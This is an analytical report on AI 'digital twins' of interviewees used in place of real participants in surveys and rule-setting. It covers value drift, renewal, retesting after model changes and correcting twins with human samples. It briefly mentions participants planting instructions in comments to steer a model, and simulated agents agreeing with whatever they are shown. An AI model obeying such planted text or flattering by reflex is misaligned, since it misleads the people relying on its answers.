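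Studies that follow people for longer find more change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) combined six long-running surveys from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. It found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, though these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. A later study, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argues that researchers disagreed because they had asked whether people change, not how much. Its measure suggests that change is common but usually small.

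Kiley and Vaisey conclude that an answer from two years ago generally predicts a person's current view no better than one from four years ago. A transcript's age alone should therefore matter little when a twin answers familiar questions.

### Why views on AI may be less settled

Most adults have had years to form a view on abortion or trust in other people, but a year ago few had considered whether software should be allowed to call the police. The exceptions in Kiley and Vaisey's results may therefore be a better guide to people's views on AI than the general pattern.

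In some of these exceptions, the subject of the question had changed. Confidence in the leadership of the federal executive branch had the highest φ of all the items, but only because a new president took office during one panel. φ was 0.95 in that panel and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. The term "AI assistant" likewise refers to a product that keeps changing.

Other exceptions concerned gay rights, an issue at the center of public argument. All six items on it showed some updating, in a period when prominent politicians were coming out in favor of gay marriage. On political ideology and on whether people can be trusted, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30. If views on AI follow that pattern, the twins of people in their twenties will need more frequent updates than those of older people.

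Public opinion about AI can shift suddenly and then hold steady. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. An interview from 2022 would have been a poor guide to this mood a year later, while one from late 2023 would have stayed accurate for two years. But these totals describe a general mood, and a steady total can hide people changing their minds in both directions.

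### Drift in the existing tests of twins

Park and colleagues scored the Stanford twins, which run on a model from 2026, against answers from 2024. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well a new model reconstructs people as they were in 2024, and they don't measure drift.

The researchers repeated the survey after only two weeks, so that few attitudes should have changed. For 108 of the 131 questions that Hout and Hastings had also studied, participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than Hout and Hastings' estimate of longer-term reliability. Questions that people answered unreliably over years also tended to get inconsistent answers over two weeks, so a company can use a quick retest to identify questions that are likely to give unstable results.

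No published study appears to have built twins from interviews and then tested them against the same people's new answers a year or more later. Pew's test comes closer. It built twins from 2025 survey answers and compared some of the twins' answers with 2026 surveys. But a mismatch there could mean that the person changed their mind or that the twin was wrong from the start. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask people the same questions at the time of the interview and again a year later, then compare the twin with both sets of answers and the two sets with each other.

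### How much drift costs

Without such a study, the company can still estimate the loss for a yes-or-no question. Let p be the probability that the twin matches the view the person held at the time of the interview, and s the probability that she still holds that view. The twin matches her today in two situations. Either it was right and she has not changed, which has probability ps if the two are independent, or it was wrong and she has since switched to the answer it gave, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − s). Therefore:

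present agreement = ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)

Digital twins that were right 80% of the time will match 74% of people if 90% of those people have kept their views, and 68% if 80% have.

| Agreement at the interview (p) | Agreement now if 90% keep their view | Agreement now if 80% keep their view |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% |
| 70% | 66% | 62% |

The same formula can be written as p − (1 − s)(2p − 1). For a twin with p = 0.80, each percentage point of people who change their minds lowers agreement by 0.6 points. The drop is larger for a more accurate twin and zero for one that guesses at random. With three options, as in the reporting case, fewer people will happen to switch to the twin's wrong answer. If those who switch divide evenly between the other two rules, agreement is 73% instead of 74%, and 66% instead of 68%.

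A twin's errors and a person's changes of mind may not be independent. People with weak views are probably harder to predict and also quicker to change. Suppose half the interviewees have firm views, which their twins match 95% of the time and which 98% of them keep. For the other half, the figures are 65% and 82%. The averages are still 80% and 90%, but present agreement is about 76% instead of 74%, because more of the changes happen among people whose twins were already wrong. Agreement could also fall below 74% if, for example, a scandal about false reports changed the minds of confident supporters of reporting, whose twins had been right.

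### Shifts in one direction

The formula gives the same result whichever way people's views change, but a group decision depends heavily on the direction. In the earlier yes-or-no question about reporting, 520 of the 1,000 interviewees were in favor a year ago and 480 were against. To exclude other errors, we can assume that every twin was right.

If a tenth of each side then changes its mind for unrelated personal reasons, 52 people leave the yes side and 48 join it. Support falls only from 520 to 516, and the twins still identify the majority correctly. Suppose instead that another company's assistant reports an innocent man, the police arrest him, and the story stays in the news for weeks. If 100 supporters turn against reporting and no opponents switch, support falls to 420. In both cases the twins match the current views of 90% of people, but after the arrest they still report a majority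 of 520 that no longer exists.

Interviewing more people would not reduce the error, because the same event would shift their views too. With 10,000 interviewees, the error would still be ten percentage points, but the wrong figure would look more precise.

The research on settled dispositions is also least reassuring here, because Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that their method does not capture a shock that pushes the whole population one way. Their later study partly addresses this problem by testing a model with neither lasting individual change nor any change in the average. The model fitted acceptably in 83.4% of their tests, so one-directional shifts seem uncommon on long-standing questions. They also concluded that only major public events seem to change attitudes permanently.

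The company might try to correct for an event by adding a news report to the prompt and asking how each person would answer now. But the Stanford twins reacted far more strongly than people did to differences between texts, so an article about the arrest could change the twins' tally much more than it would change real opinion.

### Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

Suppose the company knows the bus driver has changed her mind since the interview. It might argue that the transcript records her deeper values and that her new view is a reaction to the news. Medicine has an established debate about such conflicts over advance directives, in which people set out the treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

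The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of the earlier self in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed to enjoy her days. If Margo had signed a document while well that refused life-saving treatment in that condition, he thought doctors should respect it, because she had written it with a view of her whole life that she could no longer form. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo as she is now has interests of her own, and doubted that healthy people know enough about dementia to plan for it.

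Neither position helps the company, because both concern a patient who can no longer decide. A patient who can still decide may override her directive by saying so. The bus driver can still decide, so her present view should prevail over anything in the transcript. Dresser's doubt also applies with more force to the driver than to Margo, because the driver was telling her life story, not planning for a question she expected to face.

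People sometimes bind their later selves. Someone who votes early and then changes her mind usually can't change her vote, although Estonia lets online voters vote again and counts only the last ballot. An early vote binds because the voter knew the question and acted on it, and because an election has to close at some point. The company could similarly announce a closing date, accept changes until then, and apply later changes only to the next decision.

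A person might also want protection from her future self. Some people with recurring mental illness sign "Ulysses contracts", in which they ask doctors to treat them in a crisis even if they refuse at the time. Similarly, the bus driver might fear that she will abandon the strict rule because of the company's publicity, and ask that her twin keep choosing it. But an ordinary change of mind is not a crisis, and the company should not decide which of her changes are genuine. As a milder safeguard, she could specify that any change to her twin's instructions takes effect after two weeks, which would give her time to reconsider without overriding her later view.

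### Predicting reflection the person has not done

The instruction "answer as the person would" doesn't specify how much thought she has given the question. Her first reaction, her answer after reading about the care home and her answer after a weekend of discussion could all differ. The company has to choose which of these the twin should predict.

Some philosophers think that what matters is what people would want if they were better informed and had thought carefully. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a version of this idea to AI, proposing that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". The idea is attractive in the reporting case because a first reaction from someone who has never considered the question is a weak basis for a rule that affects millions of users.

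Nobody can check a prediction of what the bus driver would think after full reflection. She might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments she heard first, and a company that disliked the strict rule could always claim that she would abandon it after enough thought. But the company can test predictions about a small, specified amount of reflection. It could ask 200 interviewees to spend an hour on the care home case and arguments from both sides, then compare their answers with what their twins predicted from the same material. Even an accurate prediction would be only a forecast of the bus driver's view, because she hasn't done the thinking.

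### Expiry and renewal

An end date is the simplest protection against value drift, because it works even if nobody notices that the person's values have changed. The draft mandate for the reporting case ends after twelve months. The General Social Survey results alone might justify a longer term, but they come from older questions. An end date also protects people who forget they have a twin or never correct it. Most Habermolt users, for example, never revised an opinion.

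Renewal should take more than one click. The company could show the bus driver the answers her twin gave during the year, ask what has changed in her life or her views, and record a short new interview. If she does not reply, her twin should stop answering for her. After a renewal, the model would receive both interviews with their dates, but two hours of old material could outweigh ten minutes of new, so the company should check that the twin follows the newer passage where the two conflict. If it doesn't, someone should remove the outdated passage with her approval.

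A forecast of a person's views does not require a mandate from that person, but the interview transcript behind it can still become outdated. The company should publish the interview dates next to every estimate and stop relying on interviews that predate an event that has clearly changed opinion.

### Asking a random sample again

To estimate how much its interviewees have changed, the company can ask a random sample of them the same questions again. If 20 of 100 people give a different answer, the share of all interviewees who would do so is probably between 12% and 28%. If the twins matched 80% of the original answers (p = 0.80), they would now match somewhere between about 63% and 73% of people's current answers.

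Some of those 20 people will have given a different answer without changing their minds. To estimate how many, the company needs a second group that answers twice within two weeks. If 12 of 100 people in that group switch, drift over the year seems to account for the other eight points. But with 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about minus 2 to 18 points, so there may have been no drift. With 400 people in each group and the same switching rates, the interval would be about 3 to 13 points.

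The direction of the changes is easier to detect. If the 20 people had switched at random, a split as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time. The company should look at this split first, because a shift in one direction is the change most likely to reverse its result.

It can't yet measure change on the reporting question this way, because it didn't ask that question a year ago. It could instead use any fixed questions that people answered with the original interview, such as how much they trust the police. If there were none, it should collect answers now as a baseline for next year.

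Asking people repeatedly can also affect their views. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence that taking part in one round changed later answers to at least some questions. A person who starts to think about AI and the police because of a survey may form a real and lasting opinion, but she is then less typical of the interviewees who weren't surveyed. The company should therefore choose different people for each round.

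### Acting on events

An annual check may come months too late, so the company should also list events after which it will stop counting the twins' answers until it has asked people again. For the reporting question, the list might include a new law on reporting crimes, a widely publicized false report by any AI assistant, and a major change in what the company's own assistant can see or do. By that standard, the company should already have questioned the interviewees again after giving the assistant access to email. An outsider should decide when an event has occurred, because the company has a reason to wait if it likes the old answers.

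The day after a scandal is a poor time to poll people, however, because the poll could record anger that fades within a month. Most changes in the General Social Survey panels did not last. The company could ask one random sample immediately and another six weeks later, and use a temporary rule until then. If the release cannot wait, the company should at least state that the answers came from the week of the scandal.

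### Testing again after a model change

A company that runs its twins on another firm's model may lose access when the provider retires it. The company can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but that model's training data won't cover later events. A newer model will have been trained on more recent text, which may pull the twins towards current public opinion. The totals might even improve, although the model would have no new information about the bus driver.

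Two models with similar accuracy scores can give different answers. If each matches people on 80% of yes-or-no questions, they can still disagree with each other on up to 40%. The Stanford twins were about equally accurate on GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5, but Park and colleagues report that too little variation in answers was much less of a problem for GPT-4o's label-based twins. A company that measured this error on GPT-4o would have been wrong to assume the same figure for Claude.

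The mandate entitles each person to a comparison of the old and new twins on ten questions. This gives them a say, but it is a weak test, because if a new model changed one answer in 20, about 60% of people would see no difference in their ten answers. The company should also rerun the full accuracy test, using the real answers it has already collected. It should run the old model twice to learn how often answers change when nothing else does, then check whether the new model's changes beyond that baseline favor one rule.

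None of these measures keeps the group of interviewees representative. Kiley and Vaisey found that support for legalizing marijuana had changed mainly because younger people with different views replaced older ones, not because individuals changed their minds. Even if every twin stayed accurate, the 1,000 interviewees could eventually no longer represent the public, so the company should recruit new adult interviewees each year, particularly people who have just turned 18.

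## Combining twins with real participants without replacing them

The company needs people to test its twins, ratify their answers and show when views have changed. But once the twins seem to work, each new round of questions to real people looks like an avoidable expense. The company can then stop consulting them without anyone deciding to exclude them.

### How participation can disappear

Suppose 400 interviewees have signed the mandate, and every few months the company faces another question about when its assistant may contact an outsider. For the first question, staff try several wordings on the twins and send the clearest one to the interviewees. This is a sensible use of twins. Anthis and colleagues tried out their policy discussions on simulated people in much the same way.

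In the second round, 120 people miss the deadline, so the company counts their twins' answers, as the mandate allows. The totals look plausible, and the next rounds might go like this:

| Round | People who answered | Twins counted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 0 | Staff used the twins only to test the wording |
| 2 | 280 | 120 | Some people missed the deadline |
| 3 | 150 | 250 | Nobody sent reminders |
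| 4 | 40 | 360 | Staff contacted only people whose interviews didn't cover the question |
| 5 | 0 | 400 | The release was urgent and the twins had worked well before |

A busy manager could defend the reason for each step. Every interviewee agreed that her twin could answer for her, but none agreed that the company could stop asking people altogether.

Twins also cause less trouble because they simply pick one of the three rules. A real participant might ask who wrote the question, suggest alerting the care home's owner first, or tell a newspaper that the exercise is a sham.

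By the fifth round, the company can also no longer notice the twins' errors, because it has no new human answers to compare with the twins' answers. The claim that the twins work well is based on tests from earlier rounds, about other questions.

### What has happened and what critics predict

Replacing people with models is already common in some kinds of research and AI development. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models, including three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a benefit, and eight mentioned cost. One estimated that a model was about thirty times cheaper than workers on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Ten broadly favored substitution, and only one was critical overall.

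In one of these proposals, from 2022, Anthropic researchers had a model judge which of two replies was less harmful, following a list of written principles, and trained another model on those judgments. Paid human raters had previously judged harmfulness, and they continued to judge helpfulness. The researchers pointed out that they could change the training objective without collecting new human judgments. The method also spared people the unpleasant work of provoking harmful replies. This is a documented case of a model taking over human judgments in a process that shapes an AI system's values. But the raters were hired workers who did not represent the public, and the model did not stand in for any particular person.

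OpenAI's CoVal project, in which people ranked replies that language models had written, resembles the first round in the table.

There is less evidence about governments. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) write that policymakers have begun to adopt simulations built on language models. One project they cite dealt with emergency preparedness, which concerns how crowds behave rather than what rules people want. They expect adoption to be slow, because officials rely on people they trust and would take the blame for a faulty simulation. Voters have not been enthusiastic about AI in office either. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, an "AI mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022, according to *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*.

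Bonagiri and colleagues warn that institutions may prefer simulated publics because real participation is slower, costs more and meets more resistance. Their examples are hypothetical, and none of these authors documents a government or AI developer that replaced a public consultation with simulated people. The slide from the first round to the fifth is therefore a prediction, although its early steps have precedents.

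### A simulated public for Canada's AI strategy

In June 2026 the Canadian government released a national AI strategy that promises free AI training for everyone and aims for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034. The government reported that more than 11,000 people took part in its consultation, but they had volunteered, and critics complained that there had been no public debate. Later that year, *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) simulated how adults with different skills would judge 20 of the strategy's policies.

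They drew 3,200 Canadian records from an international survey of adult skills, using some more than once to match the population, and turned each into a description of a person's education, work, health, use of technology and similar facts. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered as that person. These agents were not interview-built twins, because the survey respondents had never told an interviewer their life story. The respondents also hadn't given their views on the strategy and could not correct what the agents said.

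Each agent rated the policies from 1 to 6 on its support for them, their likely effect on adults' AI literacy, and their direct benefit to the agent's persona. Support ratings were in the upper half of the scale 99.5% of the time, compared with 56.4% for personal benefit and 35.9% for literacy. Agents based on people who had never used a digital device gave high ratings for support 90.4% of the time, but for personal benefit only 12.3% of the time. Das and colleagues call this pattern "conditional endorsement".

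Support of 99.5% is hard to believe for any set of 20 government policies, and it probably reflects the model more than it reflects Canadians' views. Language models tend to agree with whatever they are shown. When the researchers paired agents with opposite ratings to discuss a policy, the second speaker opened with explicit agreement in 91.6% of 1,533 conversations. The model may also have relied on stereotypes about people who rarely use technology, since each description stated how much the person used it. The wording of the scales also explains part of the gap, because someone can strongly support a privacy law without expecting it to teach anyone about AI.

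The authors acknowledge most of these problems. They say the ratings are not estimates of public opinion and cannot replace consultation with Indigenous communities, displaced workers or people without digital access. They have not yet compared the agents' ratings with real people's. But they still recommend how governments should design training programs and consent procedures, based partly on what the agents said. A hurried reader might remember these recommendations without the caveats.

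The simulation may be most useful for producing a list of practical problems to ask people about. One pair of agents generated a warning that a training allowance could reduce someone's social assistance. Another agent generated a request for paper forms and a staffed phone line for people who refuse to share their health data. An official could take such a list to a public meeting and find out which problems matter to the people there and which ones the list omits.

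### What people lose when a model replaces them

Agnew and colleagues distinguish practical objections to substitution from intrinsic ones. The practical objections are that models make things up, reflect the attitudes of the time they were trained, and represent minority views poorly. In 2024, they accepted that better models might overcome these problems. Detailed interviews have since reduced some of these problems, though Pew's twins still missed entire positions that real Americans held.

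The intrinsic objections would apply even to a perfect model. Agnew and colleagues follow Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that genuine participation gives power to people who lack it. A participant can withhold information, opt out or complain. If she thinks the process is unethical, she can go to a regulator or a journalist. When a twin replaces her, some of these powers pass to the developer and others disappear.

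Replacing participants with twins also makes answers harder to interpret. Researchers understand other people's answers partly by imagining themselves in the same position, and Agnew and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this with a language model. If the bus driver chooses the strict rule, she might distrust the police or the company, and an employee can ask her which. Her twin would also give a reason, but nobody could tell whether it was the driver's own reason.

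Agnew and colleagues allow for substitutes that people control. Participants could help set the agenda, supervise their substitutes and demand corrections, and those who want to give up their role could say so. A twin with a mandate and a log that its source person can read comes close to this arrangement. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to replacing people who were never asked.

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for simulations that inform policy:

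- Do not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical results.
- Do not simulate populations without their participation.
- Do not simulate without accountability.

The first addresses the authority a number gains once it enters an official record. Later officials may treat it as fact and adjust new models to match it, even if the original researchers called it provisional. If the company records that 80% of people with an arrested relative accept the broad rule, a designer two years later may not know that the figure came from twins. Luo and colleagues add that historical data cannot validate such simulations, because past discrimination shaped the data. This is a serious problem for predicting who will commit crimes, since arrest records partly reflect where the police were looking. It is less serious for predicting opinions, because the company can ask the people concerned.

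Under the second precondition, the people affected would help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, check the simulation against their own experience, and have a chance to contest the interpretation. Showing them only the finished results wouldn't be enough. Involving them this way would take time and reduce the savings that make twins attractive, but a dozen interviewees, including some with experience of false reports, could help write the draft rules in a few evenings.

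The third precondition requires a public record of who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated the simulation. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by the result need a formal way to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how each simulation was built and used, and to update those reports with the simulation's successes and failures.

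These preconditions reflect a concern that simulations turn political questions into technical ones. People who disagree about whether privacy matters more than catching criminals can argue about it as equals. But if the company presents a tally of twins' answers, the argument shifts to error rates and prompts, which few people outside the company can debate.

Research ethics rules may offer little protection here. A university needs approval from a review board before it experiments on people, but Bonagiri and colleagues point out that a company can simulate its users' reactions as ordinary product planning. They call for independent review in proportion to the risk, and say that simulated publics should supplement participation, not replace it.

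### Whether twins can speak for people who never take part

Defenders of twins can reply that these critics compare simulation with an ideal form of participation. Most public consultations reach very few people, so for everyone else the choice may be between a simulated voice and none.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo provide the most favorable evidence. They treated their 267 Brazilian volunteers as a whole population and tried to estimate each policy's popularity from a small sample. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267. The researchers then fine-tuned models on the sample's choices and used the models to predict the choices of about 50 more people from details such as age, education and politics. Adding these predictions raised the figure to about 75%.

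The gain was this large because the sample was tiny. Thirteen people had compared each of the 67 policies only about 13 times on average, so chance had a large effect on the ranking. With a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only about 7 to 10 percentage points. These results support using a model when an organizer can reach very few people, but the company can reach hundreds. In 2024 the researchers also thought language models were not ready for a full system of this kind, partly because some predictions changed when the two options swapped places.

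Gudiño-Rosero reprints this study in his 2026 dissertation, so the dissertation is not a second test of the claim. One of its new chapters concerns a risk for processes that mix people and models. A participant can write an opinion that instructs the model to promote one view or suppress another. If the company gave people's comments to its twins to discuss, it would need protection against such attacks.

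Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested AI stand-ins for people who are likely to abstain. The study appears to be an earlier version of *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, since it used the same number of AI personas and voting scenarios. Some of the data came from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on how to spend part of the city's budget. The researchers removed the ballots of voters with low political engagement, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions, and had AI stand-ins vote in their place. Stand-ins for the voters with low engagement restored up to 50% more of the original result than stand-ins for randomly chosen voters.

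The stand-ins were much worse at reproducing individual ballots. On a measure that compares how two ballots order each pair of projects, they agreed with their voters only 5.7% of the time in the real vote and 28% in a hypothetical vote beforehand. The overall result stayed largely the same partly because of the voting method. "Equal shares" gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can fund only projects that voter supported, so cheap projects can win with few supporters. Even when 80% of the voters were missing, this method kept 84% of the winning projects.

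All of these supposed abstainers had voted, so the researchers could check the stand-ins against real ballots. People who really abstain may have different views, and there are no ballots to check their stand-ins against. Majumdar and colleagues exclude people who abstain on purpose and do not recommend AI as a substitute for them. For other abstainers, they favor temporary stand-ins, which should become unnecessary as people return.

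Interview-built twins are even less able to help people who never take part. A night-shift worker who has no time to answer one question has probably not given a two-hour interview, so she has no twin. The company could simulate her from demographic labels, but in the Stanford study such simulations predicted people's answers barely better than guessing the most common one. It could build a twin from her conversations with the assistant, but only with her permission. Interview-built twins can stand in for people who were interviewed but are unavailable now, such as someone in the hospital. To hear from the night-shift worker, the company should call her at a time that suits her and pay her for answering.

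### Correcting the twins with people's answers

The company can also combine both kinds of answers in one forecast. It asks a random sample of people who have twins, measures how far their twins were off, and corrects the overall figure by that amount:

corrected estimate = average of all twins' answers + average of (person's answer − twin's answer) among the people asked

For a yes-or-no question, each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0. In the earlier example, 52% of people would say yes to reporting, but 46.2% of their twins do. Suppose a company has 10,000 twins with those error rates and also asks 200 other people who have twins. In a typical sample, about 26 people say yes when their twins say no, and about 14 say no when their twins say yes. The average gap is (26 − 14) / 200, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 46.2 + 6 = 52.2%.

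The correction works whether the error comes from the model, the prompt or an outdated interview, but the people who answer must be a random sample. If mainly admirers of the company reply, the correction measures how wrong the twins are about admirers. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a family of such methods, known in machine learning as prediction-powered inference, and credits the main 2023 papers on it to Angelopoulos and colleagues.

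The table shows what the correction gains. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over many random samples.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 twins, uncorrected | 46.2% | 0.5 points | None, because the estimate is centered on the wrong figure |
| 200 people, no twins | 52% | 3.5 points | 200 |
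| Twins corrected by 200 people | 52% | 3.2 points | About 245 |
| The same with the best weighting | 52% | 2.8 points | About 310 |

In the last row, the twins have less influence. The formula becomes the people's average plus a weight times the difference between the average of the 10,000 twins and the average of the sampled people's own twins. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the twins. The best weight here is about 0.59, because twins that are wrong one time in five add noise as well as information. In practice, the company would estimate the weight from the people's answers.

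The uncorrected twins look by far the most precise but give the wrong majority. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) found a similar problem when it used GPT-3.5, an old model, to simulate ratings from an American election survey. When the researchers treated the simulated ratings as real, their confidence intervals contained the true average for only 3% of the 33 ratings.

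The paper also tries to estimate how people would answer a new question without asking anyone, using the gaps between people's and models' answers to earlier questions. This can work if the new question resembles the old ones. A company that had asked only about the assistant's tone and manners would have little reason to expect a similar gap on a question about calling the police.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tested ways to correct simulated answers with human ones, using two surveys on nutrition, politics and economics. Simulated answers alone had a bias of 24% to 86%, and correction brought it below 5%. But correction increased the effective sample size by at most 14%, so 200 people's answers would be as informative as those of at most 228 people.

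### Why more twins barely help

The corrected estimate has two sources of uncertainty. Random variation in which people have twins contributes 0.5 points with 10,000 twins. Random variation in the measured gap contributes about 3.15 points, because the gap is measured on only 200 people. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is 3.2 points.

Adding more twins reduces only the smaller source. With a million twins instead of 10,000, the 200 people would be worth about 251 people instead of 245, so the 990,000 extra interviews would help about as much as asking six more people. With only the 1,000 twins the developer already has, including those of the people it asks, the figure would be about 239.

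With the best weighting and unlimited twins, n people's answers are as informative as the answers of n / (1 − r²) people without twins, where r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. In the example, r is about 0.60, so 200 people with twins can be as informative as at most 313 without them. The average correlation in the funhouse-mirror study was only 0.20, which lowers the maximum to 208, so a company could do as well by asking eight more people. Better twins can help much more than additional ones.

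Krsteski and colleagues also found that, when the number of human answers is fixed, most should go towards correcting the simulation and fewer towards fine-tuning the model. When there are several questions, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes asking more people the questions on which the model's answers are less informative. A company does not know in advance which questions those are, so it could start by asking a small group each question. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) tests how many simulated answers, up to 200 per question, can be added to a small human sample before the confidence intervals become unreliable.

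The company would learn that its twins understate support by about six points, but even with more data on the total, it would not learn which of the remaining twins are wrong. The corrected figure is therefore a forecast of the total and does not turn the twins' answers into votes. The figure may also hide errors about smaller groups, because few of their members will be among the 200 people asked.

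### Rules that keep people in the process

Before each decision, the company should set a minimum number of people who must answer the question themselves. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that no single minimum suits every case, because the right number depends on factors such as the response rate, the groups involved and how much answers vary. If the danger-to-life rule really leads by 36 points, 200 people are enough to confirm it. Without twins, confirming a 52% majority takes about 2,400 people, more than the company has interviewed. It would have to recruit more people or admit that the result is too close to call.

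The minimum should also cover the groups that a rule affects most, such as people who have experienced false reports. Twins must not count towards it. If too few people respond, the company should extend the deadline or adopt a temporary rule. It can't easily claim that it lacks the money, since 400 answers would cost $12,000 at the $30 each that the Stanford project paid for repeating its surveys.

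The company should also report the results for people and twins separately. For the yes-or-no question, it might write: "We asked 400 people, and 208 answered yes. Our 1,000 twins answered yes 46% of the time. Using the people's answers to correct the twins, we estimate support at 52%, give or take about five points." Readers can then see that the twins alone would have produced a different majority. They couldn't see this from a single figure for "participants" that included the twins.

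When people and twins disagree, the people's answers should prevail. If the bus driver answers a question herself, her answer replaces her twin's. For totals, the company should use either the people's results or an estimate corrected by them, never the twins' uncorrected total. This should apply even when the disagreement isn't statistically significant, because requiring significance would favor the twins whenever the human sample is small. With 200 people, a gap of 5.8 points could easily be due to chance, so a company that required significance would keep the twins' result and announce the wrong majority.

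This rule should also cover objections to the question itself. If 30 people write that none of the three drafts is acceptable because the assistant should first alert the care home's owner, the company should not dismiss them on the grounds that 1,000 twins chose among the drafts, since the twins had no way to raise that objection.

Finally, after every round, the company should publish how many people it invited, how many answered or refused, how many twins it counted, and why. If the company had done this from the start, outsiders would have seen the number of people fall from 280 to 150 in the third round and could have asked why nobody sent reminders. The company could also commit to getting an independent body's approval before it counts more twins than people.

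A company could ask 400 people every time and ignore them all, so it should report what it changed because of their answers as well as how many people it asked. It should start with whether the next draft includes the care home's owner.
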